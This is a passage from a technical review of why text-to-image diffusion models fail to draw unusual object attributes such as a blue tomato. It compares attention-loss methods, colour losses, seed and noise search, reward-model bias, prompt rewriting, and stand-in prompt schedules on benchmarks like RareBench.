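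They then tried four losses that reduce the overlap between objects' maps. The best one finds the centre of each object's map and moves the centres apart. Human raters gave one point for a complete object and half a point for a partial one. On new prompts with two objects, Stable Diffusion scored 57.5%, Attend-and-Excite 69.6% and the new loss 80.8%. With three objects, an automatic test detected all three in 15% of images from Stable Diffusion, 53% from Attend-and-Excite and 74% from the new loss. Adding a term that strengthens attention hardly improved the results.

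Marioriyad and colleagues call overlap the "root cause" of missing objects. Their experiments are good evidence that reducing overlap brings objects back. The correlation between overlap and missing objects is weaker evidence that overlap is the cause, because a missing object could also produce overlap. If the cat never forms, the map for "cat" has to fall on something else, perhaps the other object.

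None of this shows whether the objects have the right colours. The team also tested colour prompts from two established benchmarks, but its question-answering scores measure whether the named objects are present, so a red pomegranate would pass when the prompt asked for a blue one. Reducing overlap is also the wrong aim for an adjective and its noun, because "blue" has to affect the same patches as "tomato".

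### Do attention losses help when there is only one object?

*Color Bind* (Shomer Chai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests this most directly. It measured colours in images of one or two objects, using 35 colour names that older versions of Stable Diffusion draw reliably. For two objects, the requested colours were either similar or very different. A program outlined each object, found its main colours and took the one nearest to the target, as long as it covered at least a fifth of the object. The image passed if the distance between that colour and the target in CIELAB was within 10.

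For the last column of the table, the program accepted either colour from the prompt on either object, so colours that swapped or leaked between the objects no longer counted as errors. All figures are percentages.

| Method | One object | Two objects, similar colours | Two objects, different colours | Different colours, either accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 51 | 38 | 28 | 45 |
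| Attend-and-Excite | 55 | 46 | 38 | 46 |
| SynGen | 45 | 49 | 56 | 57 |
| FLUX.1 | 56 | 54 | 49 | 51 |

SynGen doubled Stable Diffusion's accuracy for two objects in different colours, but lowered it for a single object. One would expect this from a loss that works mainly by keeping unrelated words apart.

Shomer Chai and colleagues conclude that all five correction methods in their study make the colours of single objects worse. All five did increase the average distance from the target colour, but accuracy rose slightly for Attend-and-Excite. The two measures can disagree because a few very wrong colours raise the average distance a lot but count as only a few failures. Neither measure shows a large benefit for single objects.

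Accepting either colour, as the last column does, raised SynGen's score by only one point, so SynGen had already removed nearly all the confusion between the two objects. But 43% of its results still failed because the colour matched neither request, a problem that better binding can't fix.

Most of these remaining failures are probably wrong shades rather than overrides, because the benchmark's designers deliberately excluded objects with a dominant colour, such as bananas. The 19 objects it uses include shirts, cars and umbrellas. Including bananas would have created an extra problem that the attention losses have no obvious way to solve.

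### Adding a loss on the colour itself

Shomer Chai and colleagues also developed Color Bind, a method that measures the colour directly. It edits a finished image from any model. The user supplies the prompt and the exact red, green and blue (RGB) values wanted for each object.

The program removes the colour words from the prompt, so "a teal cup and a pink spoon" becomes "a cup and a spoon". It then runs the diffusion process in reverse to find a noisy latent that would produce the original image. It generates two images from this latent with Stable Diffusion 1.5, one with the short prompt and one with the full prompt.

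The short prompt provides a reference for where each object should be. An attention loss pushes the maps for both "pink" and "spoon" in the full prompt to match the map for "spoon" in the short one. The method applies this loss during the first 35 of 50 steps, with up to ten corrections per step. On its own, this loss has the same weakness as SynGen, because the map for "pink" could cover the spoon perfectly without making the spoon pink.

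From step 25 onwards, the program adds a colour loss. It decodes the current latent into a rough image, takes the average colour of the object and compares it with the target $c$:

$$L_{\text{colour}} = \left\lVert \frac{\sum_p A_p\, D(z_t)_p}{\sum_p A_p} - c \right\rVert^2$$

Here $D(z_t)_p$ is the colour of the decoded image at position $p$, and $A_p$ is the value of the colour word's map there. A separate outline limits the correction to the object. To preserve the rest of the picture, the program also copies much of the self-attention from the version without colours and blends that version's background back in.

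Unlike the attention losses, this one distinguishes a red tomato from a blue one. Suppose RGB values run from 0 to 1, the tomato's average is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the target is (0.1, 0.2, 0.8). The squared distance is $0.7^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.99$, even if the attention maps for "blue" and "tomato" coincide. The gradient update therefore reduces the red and increases the blue.

The loss depends only on the average colour, so a tomato that was half pure red and half pure blue would match a purple target. Keeping the shading and structure of the original image makes such a result less likely.

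Color Bind improved colour accuracy for every model in the study. For two objects in different colours, accuracy rose from 28% to 48% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 49% to 63% for FLUX.1 and from 56% to 73% for SynGen. The gains for similar colours were about the same. These figures exclude images in which the program could not find two separate objects, so they measure recolouring rather than the whole task.

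Other editing programs usually did worse than Color Bind. On FLUX.1's images with different colours, the best of the five alternatives gained 6 points, compared with 14 for Color Bind. On images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the gains were closer, at 20 and 24 points.

A colour loss does not always work this well. The same study tested RichText, which applies a colour loss to the latent during generation. Its accuracy on single objects was 29%, compared with 53% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model it builds on. In this test, RichText received the colour only as RGB values, with no colour word in the prompt. A colour loss may work better when the prompt also names the colour, but the two methods differ in too many ways to be sure.

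It is still uncertain whether Color Bind can reliably turn a tomato blue. The paper explains its attention loss with the prompt "a photo of a blue banana", but the benchmark contains no bananas. The editing model might be less likely to make such a change than to turn a spoon pink. However, the colour loss acts until the final steps, so the model has little opportunity to restore the usual colour. The earlier experiment that steered FLUX's latents towards requested colours is also encouraging, since its prompts included some objects with strong default colours.

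The method is also slow, taking about a minute and a half per edit on one graphics card, compared with a few seconds for Attend-and-Excite. The user has to know the exact colour in advance, and someone with that colour and an outline of the tomato could do much of the same edit in an ordinary photo editor. A colour loss also can't add thorns to a dolphin or hair to an octopus, because it only measures the average RGB value.

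### Newer models and other unusual attributes

Most results for attention losses come from Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, which date from 2022. These results are now mainly of historical interest as estimates of how well image models perform. Marioriyad and colleagues also got improvements with the larger SDXL, but for missing objects rather than attributes.

Newer models may need this kind of correction less. In the colour test by Shomer Chai and colleagues, adding a second object in a very different colour reduced FLUX.1's accuracy by only 7 points, compared with 35 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Accepting either colour as correct raised FLUX.1's score by only 2 points. Mixing up the two objects' colours, which SynGen corrects well, was therefore a small part of FLUX.1's errors on those prompts. Overrides remain common in FLUX.1 when the object has a strong default, as with the red stop signs and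 pomegranates.

The losses also need some adaptation for FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, where a program would have to extract the relevant weights from the joint attention. Color Bind avoids this by using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit FLUX.1's finished images, so its success doesn't show that the same losses would work inside FLUX.1.

The reasoning behind Attend-and-Excite is also weaker for FLUX.1, because the model's main text encoder puts little of the colour into the object's vector. SynGen seems a better fit, because it pushes the colour word and the object word to apply to the same part of the image.

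*Not All Thats Rare Is Lost* (Ruan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) also lists SynGen's scores beside those of newer models on RareBench, a set of prompts for unusual combinations, with GPT-4o as the judge. On single objects with unusual properties, SynGen scored 61.3 out of 100, Sana 61.1, FLUX.1 56.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 48.5. For unusual textures, SynGen scored 54.4, above FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 but well below Sana's 72.5.

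A method designed for prompts with several objects did surprisingly well on single ones. This may be because many rare properties, like the octopus's hair, don't require the model to remove a default. If the model has largely ignored the word "hairy", moving that word's map onto the animal might be enough to make some hair appear.

The scores are too uncertain to support that explanation on their own. Ruan and colleagues copied SynGen's results from an earlier paper but generated new images for the other models with five seeds. FLUX.1's score for properties had a standard deviation of 5.6, larger than the difference between its score and SynGen's. The table also omits the older Stable Diffusion model that SynGen builds on, so it can't show how much of SynGen's score comes from the correction.

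SynGen did worst on the three types of RareBench prompt with several objects, where its loss should have been most useful. It scored between 29 and 33 on these, while FLUX.1, a newer model, scored between 44 and 60. FLUX.1's general ability to compose a scene probably mattered more there than SynGen's control over attention.

For rare pairs, *ADAPT* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) still uses attention scores, but to schedule the prompts that guide different parts of the generation. This changes the text guidance the model receives, so the method doesn't depend on an attention loss to produce the unusual attribute.

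## Does trying other starting noise or other wording help?

Trying other starting noise helps only if the model draws the requested colour at least occasionally. Rewording can raise the chance of success, but the largest gains come on prompts that require some reasoning, which "a blue tomato" does not. There is little direct evidence on how well either remedy works for rare pairs of object and attribute, because most studies report average scores over many kinds of prompt.

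### Drawing several images and keeping the best

The simplest search generates $N$ images with different seeds and keeps the best one. If each image has a probability $p$ of showing the requested colour, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $N = 20$, the chance of at least one correct image is 64%. At FLUX.1's success rate of about one in six for the white stop sign, black ladybug and blue pomegranate, ten images would give an 84% chance. With $p = 0$, the chance is zero for any number of images, so no search of this kind can help.

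It is hard to tell a small $p$, the chance that a single image shows the requested attribute, from zero. Even if $p$ were 14%, all 20 images in a set would fail about 5% of the time. If $p$ were 5%, it would take 59 images to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

The formula also applies to one prompt at a time, so using a model's average success rate can give the wrong answer. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of images for half of its prompts and never succeeds on the other half. Its average is 5%, and the formula would then predict that drawing 20 images per prompt solves 64% of the prompts. It would actually solve only 44%, and drawing more images could never solve more than half.

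Some requests seem to have a $p$ close to zero. In *Rethinking Prompt Design for Inference-time Scaling in Text-to-Visual Generation*, Kim, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the example of "a shoe with no laces, standing alone". Every image they generated showed a shoe with laces.

The search also needs a judge to recognise successes. A person can see at a glance whether a tomato is blue, but an automatic search relies on a model, and VLMs can be weak judges of colour. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of blue tomatoes and wrongly accepts 5% of red ones. With $p = 0.05$, it would accept 450 blue tomatoes and 475 red ones out of every 10,000 images, so more than half of the accepted images would show the wrong colour.

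In the same study, Kim and colleagues used a 50-step version of FLUX.1 to generate 20 images for each of 320 complex prompts, and kept the image with the highest VQAScore. Compared with generating a single image, this raised the average VQAScore from 0.718 to 0.783. But a separate measure of how well the image matched the prompt, which wasn't used for selection, rose only from 0.681 to 0.682. This may be partly because VQAScore failed to identify the better images, but it's also possible that the 20 images rarely included a much better one.

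### Optimising the starting noise

A program can improve the starting noise step by step instead of drawing it at random. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) does this with reward models, which are networks that score how good an image is for a given prompt, usually after training on human ratings. ReNO changes only the starting noise and scores the finished image, unlike the methods that take gradient steps on attention maps during generation.

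The program generates an image, scores it and works backwards through the generator to find how a small change to the noise would affect the score. It then updates the noise $\epsilon$:

$$\epsilon' = \epsilon + \eta\,\nabla_{\epsilon}\Big[K(\epsilon) + \sum_i \lambda_i R_i\big(G(\epsilon, c), c\big)\Big]$$

Here $G(\epsilon, c)$ is the image generated from the noise and the prompt $c$, each $R_i$ is a reward model's score, $\lambda_i$ is its weight and $\eta$ is the step size. The term $K$ keeps the noise close to what the generator saw in training:

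$$K(\epsilon) = (d-1)\log\lVert\epsilon\rVert - \frac{\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2}{2}$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the noise. $K$ is highest when the length of $\epsilon$ is $\sqrt{d-1}$. For a latent of 16,384 numbers that is 128, about the length of ordinary random noise. After 50 updates, the program keeps the highest-scoring image it produced along the way.

Eyring and colleagues use models that generate an image in one step, because working backwards through many denoising steps makes the gradients unstable. Their method, ReNO, takes 20 to 50 seconds per image. DOODL, an earlier method that optimised the noise of a 50-step model, took 20 minutes.

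ReNO raised the colour score of SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion, from 0.55 to 0.78 on T2I-CompBench. The prompts in that benchmark always include several objects, so much of the gain could come from better binding or fewer missing objects. GenEval scores one coloured object and two separately. SD-Turbo rose from 0.85 to 0.88 with one object and from 0.14 to 0.33 with two. The fast version of FLUX.1 rose from 0.78 to 0.87 and from 0.43 to 0.56. The gains for a single object are smaller, partly because there was less room for improvement, and GenEval doesn't show whether any of them came from unusual colours.

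Eyring and colleagues also tried a much simpler score, which rewards one colour channel, such as blue, and penalises the other two. About ten updates changed the colour of a car, and further updates began to change the background too. With this score, a red object can't count as blue. But cars come in many colours, so this result doesn't show that there is starting noise that would give a tomato an unusual colour.

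*CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) combines noise optimisation with the simpler search. It draws five random noises, optimises each one and keeps the best result. The researchers chose its four reward models by checking which scores agreed best with human judgements of how well an image matches its prompt. CLIPScore, which ReNO uses, was never among the best.

The table gives colour scores for two one-step models. The automatic scores come from T2I-CompBench++. For the human scores, raters judged images from 200 prompts covering colour and seven other categories.

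| Method | SD-Turbo, automatic | SD-Turbo, human | SDXL-Turbo, automatic | SDXL-Turbo, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image, no search | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Keeping the best of several images | 0.75 | – | 0.79 | – |
| ReNO | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Optimising one noise with CARINOX's rewards | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CARINOX | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Keeping the best of several images did about as well as ReNO on the automatic score, so the choice of reward models can matter as much as the gradient steps. The human scores also confirm that CARINOX improved the images, not just the automatic score.

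However, the benefit levelled off at about five starting noises and 50 updates. Some objects, such as a requested blue book, never appeared no matter how long the program optimised the noise. Almost no starting noise may work for these prompts, or the search may have stopped at a local maximum. Kasaei and colleagues don't report separate results for rare pairs.

Searching is also slow with larger models. *Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion* (2026) applied a newer search to Qwen-Image, and the time per image rose from 11 seconds to 260.

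### Using reference images to find the noise

In *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) suggest that a model learns to turn almost any starting noise into a good picture of a common object, but only a small part of the possible noise into a good picture of a rare one. If so, the model can already draw rare objects, and the problem is finding the right noise.

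SeedSelect needs a few reference pictures, typically three to five. It generates an image, then measures how far the image's CLIP vector is from the average CLIP vector of the reference pictures, and how far the image's latent is from the latents of the reference pictures. It then changes the starting noise to reduce a weighted sum of these two distances. The first image takes one to four minutes, and later images of the same object take a second or two.

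Human raters compared SeedSelect with a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on real photographs of the same classes. For classes with fewer than 10,000 training examples, they chose SeedSelect's image as the better match 69% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 16% of the time, and rejected both the rest of the time. For classes with over a million examples, the two were almost tied.

SeedSelect was tested on rare objects, such as pay phones and oxygen masks, not on rare pairings of an object and an attribute. A model asked for a blue tomato may draw the usual red one, but a pay phone has no more common version that could replace it in this way. Samuel and colleagues also found that image quality was poor when the training data contained only a few examples of a concept, which may be true of blue tomatoes. A follow-up, *Lightning-Fast Image Inversion and Editing for Text-to-Image Diffusion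 Models* (2023), looks for better starting noise for SeedSelect, but it also tests whole classes of object.

SeedSelect has one advantage over the attention losses. If the reference pictures show blue tomatoes, a red tomato will be far from them by both distance measures. But the user would have to make these pictures, perhaps by recolouring photographs, and could then just use one of them, so the method makes more sense for someone who needs many different images.

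The starting noise can at least determine an attribute that the prompt leaves open. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a search like SeedSelect to find noise that produced an Asian female doctor from the prompt "A photo of a doctor". Overcoming a default is harder without help from the prompt, so this result is encouraging for prompts that also name the attribute. But models have seen many photographs of Asian female doctors, so the result may not extend to attributes that are rare in training images.

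### When the reward model has the same default

A reward model learns from pictures and ratings that reflect how things usually look, so it may score a red tomato higher than a blue one. The search would then favor red tomatoes even when the prompt specifies blue.

Abdel Magid and colleagues found this effect with race. They ran ReNO with one reward model at a time, starting from the noise they had found for different groups of people and using a prompt that didn't mention race. With HPS as the reward model, 89% of the images that didn't initially show a White person showed one after optimisation, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. Images that began with a White person almost always kept one.

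Part of this shift could have come from the image generator, since almost any change to carefully chosen noise might bring back its own default. The team tested this by lowering the reward instead of raising it, and the images mostly kept their original group. The reward models therefore seem to have caused much of the shift.

The scores also followed real-world frequencies. When the prompt named an occupation, reward models tended to score faces higher if they matched the gender most common in that occupation. By analogy, a reward model would favour yellow bananas and red tomatoes.

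Unlike these prompts, "a blue tomato" names the attribute, so a reward model should give some credit for the right colour. The search helps only if that credit outweighs the penalty for an unusual picture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tomato gains 1 point for being blue but loses 1.5 for not looking like a normal tomato. If 20 images included one blue tomato, the search would keep a red one. Drawing more images would make a red result more likely, because the search would keep a blue tomato only if every image showed one. If the credit were 1.5 points and the penalty 1, the search would keep the blue tomato.

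None of these studies measured that balance for colours. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that reward models scored attractive faces higher whatever the caption, so at least some biases don't depend on the prompt. ReNO and CARINOX both use HPS and ImageReward, the two reward models that shifted race the most. Both methods' higher colour scores show that these reward models usually reward a correct colour, but those tests probably used mostly ordinary colours.

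A better judge could reduce the risk. When Lei and colleagues used Gemini to score counterfactual images, they warned it that image models often draw the normal object and told it to check the main subject carefully. A program could also measure colour directly from the object's pixels, as GenColorBench does.

### Rewriting the prompt during the search

If every image fails in the same way, changing the prompt makes more sense than drawing more images from it. The method that Kim and colleagues developed, called PRIS, spends half of its images on finding out what goes wrong:

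1. It generates ten images from the original prompt.
2. A VLM breaks the prompt into separate facts and checks each image for them.
3. The program keeps the five images that satisfy the most facts and looks for any fact that fails in more than half of them.
4. A language model rewrites the prompt to emphasise those facts.
5. The program generates ten more images from the new wording, reusing the noise of the five best images.

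In step 2, the VLM describes the image, and the program compares the description with each fact. If the description doesn't mention the colour, the VLM answers an open question about it. The check avoids yes-or-no questions such as "is the tomato blue?" because VLMs tend to answer yes.

On the separate measure, a single image scored 0.681 and the best of 20 images scored 0.682. PRIS scored 0.707 with the same number of images, so the new wording made the difference. But much of the benefit may come from simply having a more detailed prompt. When a language model expanded every prompt before the search began, the best of 20 images scored 0.710 and PRIS scored 0.713.

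Rewording helped with a default in one example, where the prompt asked for wooden spoons and plates and said that only the fork was not wooden. The ordinary search still produced wooden forks. PRIS changed the wording to "a single silver fork" and produced one. The new prompt described what to draw instead of using a negation, which is probably easier for an image model to follow. "A blue tomato" already describes what to draw, so a rewriter can only repeat the blue or describe it in more detail.

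Another risk is that the rewriter changes the request. "A blue ceramic tomato" might be much easier to draw, but the user may have wanted a real one. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2025) introduces RATTPO, a method that guards against this by using a reward model to score every image against the original prompt. It tries 160 wordings, and after each round a language model compares the high-scoring and low-scoring ones to guess what raises the score. This worked better than paraphrasing the prompt many times and keeping the best version. The guesses mostly concern details the prompt leaves open or vague, such as the lighting, so they may do little for a colour the prompt already names. And if the reward model gives red tomatoes higher scores, the rewriter will learn to steer prompts towards red tomatoes.

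### How many failures come from the wording?

Gan, Tinaz and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptMix++*, tried to separate what a model can't draw from what it fails to draw because of the wording. They used an existing benchmark whose prompts combine randomly chosen concepts, such as an object, a colour, a texture and a number. For each prompt, GPT-4o looked at the generated image, explained what was missing and proposed a better wording, usually over five rounds. They then generated five images from the original prompt and five from the final one.

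An image passed only if it met every criterion. The table gives the percentage of images that passed with each set of prompts, original and rewritten.

| Model | Two criteria | Four criteria | Eight criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 82.4 → 88.2 | 46.0 → 60.5 | 8.5 → 12.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (medium) | 73.6 → 87.7 | 35.1 → 51.2 | 6.7 → 12.3 |
| Playground 2.5 | 73.2 → 83.1 | 24.1 → 35.1 | 0.3 → 1.9 |

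On prompts with two criteria, which are the closest to "a blue tomato", having GPT-4o rewrite the prompt removed about a third of the failures for DALL-E 3 and just over half for Stable Diffusion 3.5. A fair share of the failures on simple prompts therefore comes from the wording rather than from the model's inability. With eight criteria, most images failed no matter how GPT-4o phrased the prompt.

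The results also show that failures cluster on particular prompts. With four criteria, Stable Diffusion 3.5 succeeded on 35% of images. If every prompt had the same chance, five tries would produce at least one success for 88% of prompts. The actual figure was 60%, so many prompts must have had a much lower chance than average. Rewriting the prompts raised it to 78%. New wording can therefore help when generating a few more images from the same prompt would probably have failed.

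GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and judged the results, so some of the gain may come from wording that produces images GPT-4o tends to accept. But prompts tuned for DALL-E 3 worked almost as well with Stable Diffusion 3.5, which suggests that the new wording was clearer in general.

Of the categories tested, including colour, shape improved most for DALL-E 3, position and size for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and texture for Playground 2.5. Random combinations produce some rare pairs, such as cows made of glass, but Gan and colleagues don't score them separately from ordinary ones.

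### A stronger rewriter on a harder test

Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) report the biggest gain from rewriting prompts, in *GenOlympiad*, a benchmark of prompts that leading image models fail. Its 801 tasks fall into nine categories, one of which is counterfactual instructions. Claude Opus 5 proposed about 1,600 task ideas based on examples written by people. The team then tested five image models and kept only the tasks on which they did badly.

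Each task has its own scoring program, which first uses a VLM to answer easy questions, such as whether the image contains any dice, and gives a score of zero if any answer is no. For most of the hard questions, the VLM marks the relevant objects with boxes or lines, and ordinary code counts or measures them. The strict score is the percentage of tasks on which every hard requirement is met, and the relaxed score gives partial credit. The programs' answers matched human annotators' answers on 95% of 365 questions.

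On counterfactual tasks, Google's Nano Banana Pro had the highest strict score of any image model, 27.8. Seedream 5.0 Pro scored 24.1 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 23.0. Open models such as Qwen-Image, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.2 scored below 4.

Hu and colleagues then ran GPT-Image-2.5 on prompts rewritten by two language models. PromptEnhancer-32B specialises in rewriting image prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model with strong reasoning.

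| Prompts | All tasks, strict | Counterfactual, strict | Counterfactual, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.9 | 23.0 | 36.4 |
| Original, second run | 14.2 | 18.4 | 35.1 |
| Rewritten by PromptEnhancer-32B | 15.1 | 21.3 | 33.9 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 33.0 | 48.7 |

Rewriting the prompts with PromptEnhancer-32B made almost no difference. Rewriting them with GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled the overall score, but the gain on counterfactual tasks was smaller, at 10 to 15 points depending on which of two runs of the original prompts is the baseline. Those runs differ by almost 5 points, so the counterfactual gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Tasks that require a calculation, such as drawing 23 dice that add up to 131, contributed much more to the overall gain. Their strict score rose from 6.5 to 55.8.

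Even the counterfactual tasks can require reasoning. One describes a football league where, by an odd tradition, the captain of the bottom team celebrates. The prompt gives the match results and shirt colours but doesn't name the bottom team. GPT-5.6 Sol can work out that the bottom team wears purple and put that in the new prompt. The image model then only has to draw a celebrating player in purple, although it may still default to showing the winners celebrating.

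GPT-5.6 Sol also attempted the tasks without an image model, by writing code to draw each picture. It scored 32.2 on the counterfactual tasks, about the same as GPT-Image-2.5 with its rewritten prompts. A program can colour a shape blue as easily as red, so many of these failures probably have causes other than a visual default.

The gain is therefore weak evidence that rewriting the prompt fixes overrides. It fits the earlier result for BAGEL, which followed counterfactual prompts better when it generated reasoning in text before the image.

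## Can the text guidance be changed to favour the unusual attribute?

Changing the text guidance can make many unusual attributes, such as hair on a frog or stripes on a duck, much more likely to appear. There is far less evidence that it can turn a tomato blue. Most of these methods guide part of the generation with a common phrase in place of the rare one. Others push the image away from the object's usual appearance. None changes the model's weights.

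### What RareBench measures

Most of the evidence comes from RareBench, a set of 320 prompts that Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Rare-to-Frequent*. The prompts are split evenly into eight categories. Five describe a single object: property ("a hairy frog"), shape ("a banana-shaped apple"), texture (a tiger-striped lizard), action ("a yawning crab") and complex ("a rainbow elephant spitting fire"). The other three describe several objects side by side, in a relation (such as a thorny snake coiling around a star-shaped drum), or in a more complicated scene.

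To write the prompts, the team listed 42 attributes and asked GPT-4o for objects that rarely or never have them. People then picked the rarest and most interesting combinations and wrote the complex prompts themselves.

GPT-4o also scores the images, from 1 for a failure to 5 for a perfect match, and the team converts these scores to a scale from 0 to 100. An image that shows some of the prompt but leaves out a key part gets a 3, which becomes 50. A picture of an ordinary frog could therefore score 50 for "a hairy frog", so a category average of 50 doesn't mean that half the images were right.

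None of the 42 attributes is a plain colour. The closest is a black and white checked pattern. Many of the others only add something, such as horns on a lion. The shape and texture prompts come closer to overriding an object's usual attributes, because a banana-shaped apple has to lose its round shape and a glass peach its skin.

### From a hairy animal to a hairy frog

The method that Park and colleagues tested on these prompts is called R2F, short for "rare to frequent". With 50 denoising steps, it handles "a hairy frog" like this:

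1. A language model, GPT-4o by default, finds the rare phrase and separates its noun from its attribute.
2. It replaces the noun with one that more often has the attribute, which gives "a hairy animal".
3. It rates how much fine detail the attribute needs, from 1 to 5. Hair gets a 5.
4. For the first 40 steps, the program alternates between "a hairy animal" and "a hairy frog".
5. For the last 10 steps, it uses only "a hairy frog".

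The alternation lasts 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 steps, depending on the rating. A banana-shaped apple gets a 1 because a rough shape forms early and needs little detail, so the stand-in is used only in the first five steps. If the language model finds nothing rare in the prompt, as with "a running dog", R2F does not change the prompt.

The idea came from an experiment in which Stable Diffusion 3 drew flower-patterned animals less accurately the rarer the animal was in captions. The results improved considerably when the team used "flower-patterned bear" for a few early steps and then returned to the original prompt.

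Park and colleagues also prove that mixing two predictions can help in a simplified case. If $\epsilon_R$ is the model's noise prediction for the rare prompt and $\epsilon_F$ its prediction for the stand-in, the mixture is

$$\alpha\,\epsilon_R + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon_F$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Their images have only two dimensions, one for the attribute and one for the object. For the rare prompt, the model gets both right on average, but its results vary far too much in the attribute. For the stand-in, it gets the attribute right every time but draws a different object. If the variation is large enough, some mixture comes closer to the true images than the rare prompt does alone.

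An override is slightly different from this, because the model's average colour is wrong too. When asked for a blue tomato, the model keeps drawing red ones rather than a range of colours that averages to blue. A stand-in such as "a blue ball" might still pull that average towards blue, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

### Why the stand-in leaves traces

A stand-in helps because the model can draw it reliably, but anything it contributes to the early image may remain in the final one. In one test, Park and colleagues generated a complete image from the stand-in and then edited it to match the rare prompt. For "a zebra-striped duck", most of the zebra remained after editing. This method scored 46.9 on texture, compared with 81.9 for R2F and 53.1 for Stable Diffusion 3 without a stand-in.

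Mixing the two prompts at every step avoided some of this but produced odd or blurry images. Mixing the latents scored 69.4 on texture, and mixing the text embeddings scored 58.1. Park and colleagues suggest the image problems may be because the network was not trained on such blends. Alternating gives the network a real prompt at every step.

Huberman and colleagues found that even R2F often merged features of the two concepts in prompts such as "a bodybuilder balancing on pointe shoes". They attribute this to the first few steps settling the layout and overall shape, which a later prompt can't undo.

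The paper's own method, Stage-Aware Prompting (SAP), therefore chooses a stand-in that already has the right layout and replaces it early, without alternating. For "a lion is doing a handstand", SAP uses "a man is doing a handstand in the park" for steps 1 to 4, a man in a lion costume for steps 5 and 6, and the lion for the remaining 44.

The choice of stand-in matters a lot. Used alone, the prompt for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday gave a night scene with a moon. Starting with a dog and a bird produced the right animals in daylight. But when a rat replaced the bird, the early layout had no flying animal, and the result was a sitting wolf with bat wings.

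The timing of prompt changes also matters. When the prompt for a snowman in a desert introduced the snowman at step 5 instead of step 1, the snowman came out smaller because the desert had already taken up the space. A stand-in can also stay in the prompt too long. If the prompt starts with real ducklings and doesn't switch to rubber ones until step 14, only fine details change.

### Choosing when to switch

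R2F relies on a language model's guess about when to drop the stand-in. Two later methods use measurements from the image model instead.

Ruan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation*, a revised version of *Not All Thats Rare Is Lost*, argue that a fixed schedule can't suit every prompt and model. In the earlier version, Ruan and colleagues compare the model's predictions for the two prompts at each step:

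$$\delta_t = \frac{\lVert \epsilon_F - \epsilon_R \rVert}{\lVert \epsilon_F \rVert}$$

The program switches to the rare prompt once $\delta_t$ falls below a threshold. The paper argues that the stand-in has by then brought the image close enough for the rare prompt to take over. Switching too late produced a hairless animal that never became a horse, and switching too early produced a banana shape with an incomplete watermelon.

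They also smooth the alternation between the two prompts. Before each step with the rare prompt, the program takes a trial step with the stand-in, computes the rare prompt's prediction from there, and uses it for the real step. They report that both GPT-4o and human judges rated the method above R2F.

The text has less influence as generation goes on, so the predictions for "a blue ball" and "a blue tomato" may become similar just because neither prompt matters much by then. Switching prompts at that point would be safe but too late to do much good.

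ADAPT, by Lee and colleagues, uses attention to determine when to drop the stand-in. For a prompt with one rare phrase, it does so when no word in the prompt has a peak attention above 0.025. The results are sensitive to this threshold. In a scene that included a dancing koala, the koala was missing at 0.02 and only its head appeared at 0.03.

ADAPT also changes the text vectors. Stable Diffusion 3 receives a separate vector from CLIP that summarises the whole prompt. If $c_R$ is this vector for the rare prompt and $c_F$ the one for the stand-in, ADAPT first finds the part of the rare prompt that the stand-in lacks:

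$$\Delta = c_R - \frac{c_F \cdot c_R}{\lVert c_F \rVert^2}\,c_F$$

It then adds a scaled amount of $\Delta$ to a weakened $c_F$ and uses the result throughout. On RareBench, this step alone raised R2F's average from 75.7 to 79.8. But for "a blue tomato" with "a blue ball" as the stand-in, $\Delta$ would mostly contain the tomato, perhaps with its usual red, because both prompts share the blue.

A third part of ADAPT seems better suited to overrides. It takes the attribute alone, such as "made of steel", and adds its effect inside the attention layers. With this addition and the attention-based timing, the average reached 83.1. But the strength has to stay low. At 0.15 a crocodile gained a clear checked pattern, while at 0.4 the pattern vanished.

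### Blending the two prompts at every step

The same group developed another method, which mixes the two predictions in a proportion that changes from step to step. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation*, call it AAPB. It replaces the usual prediction for the prompt with a blend:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + \omega\big[(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_R + \gamma\,\epsilon_F - \epsilon_\varnothing\big]$$

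As before, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is the prediction for an empty prompt and $\omega$ is the guidance scale. The share $\gamma$ that goes to the stand-in is

$$\gamma = \frac{1-\omega}{\omega}\cdot\frac{(\epsilon_R-\epsilon_\varnothing)\cdot(\epsilon_F-\epsilon_R)}{\lVert \epsilon_F-\epsilon_R\rVert^2}$$

This value brings the blend as close as possible to $\epsilon_R$, the model's prediction for the rare prompt without extra guidance. That seems an odd aim, because if the model tends to draw a red tomato when asked for a blue one, $\epsilon_R$ already leans towards red, and staying close to it shouldn't help.

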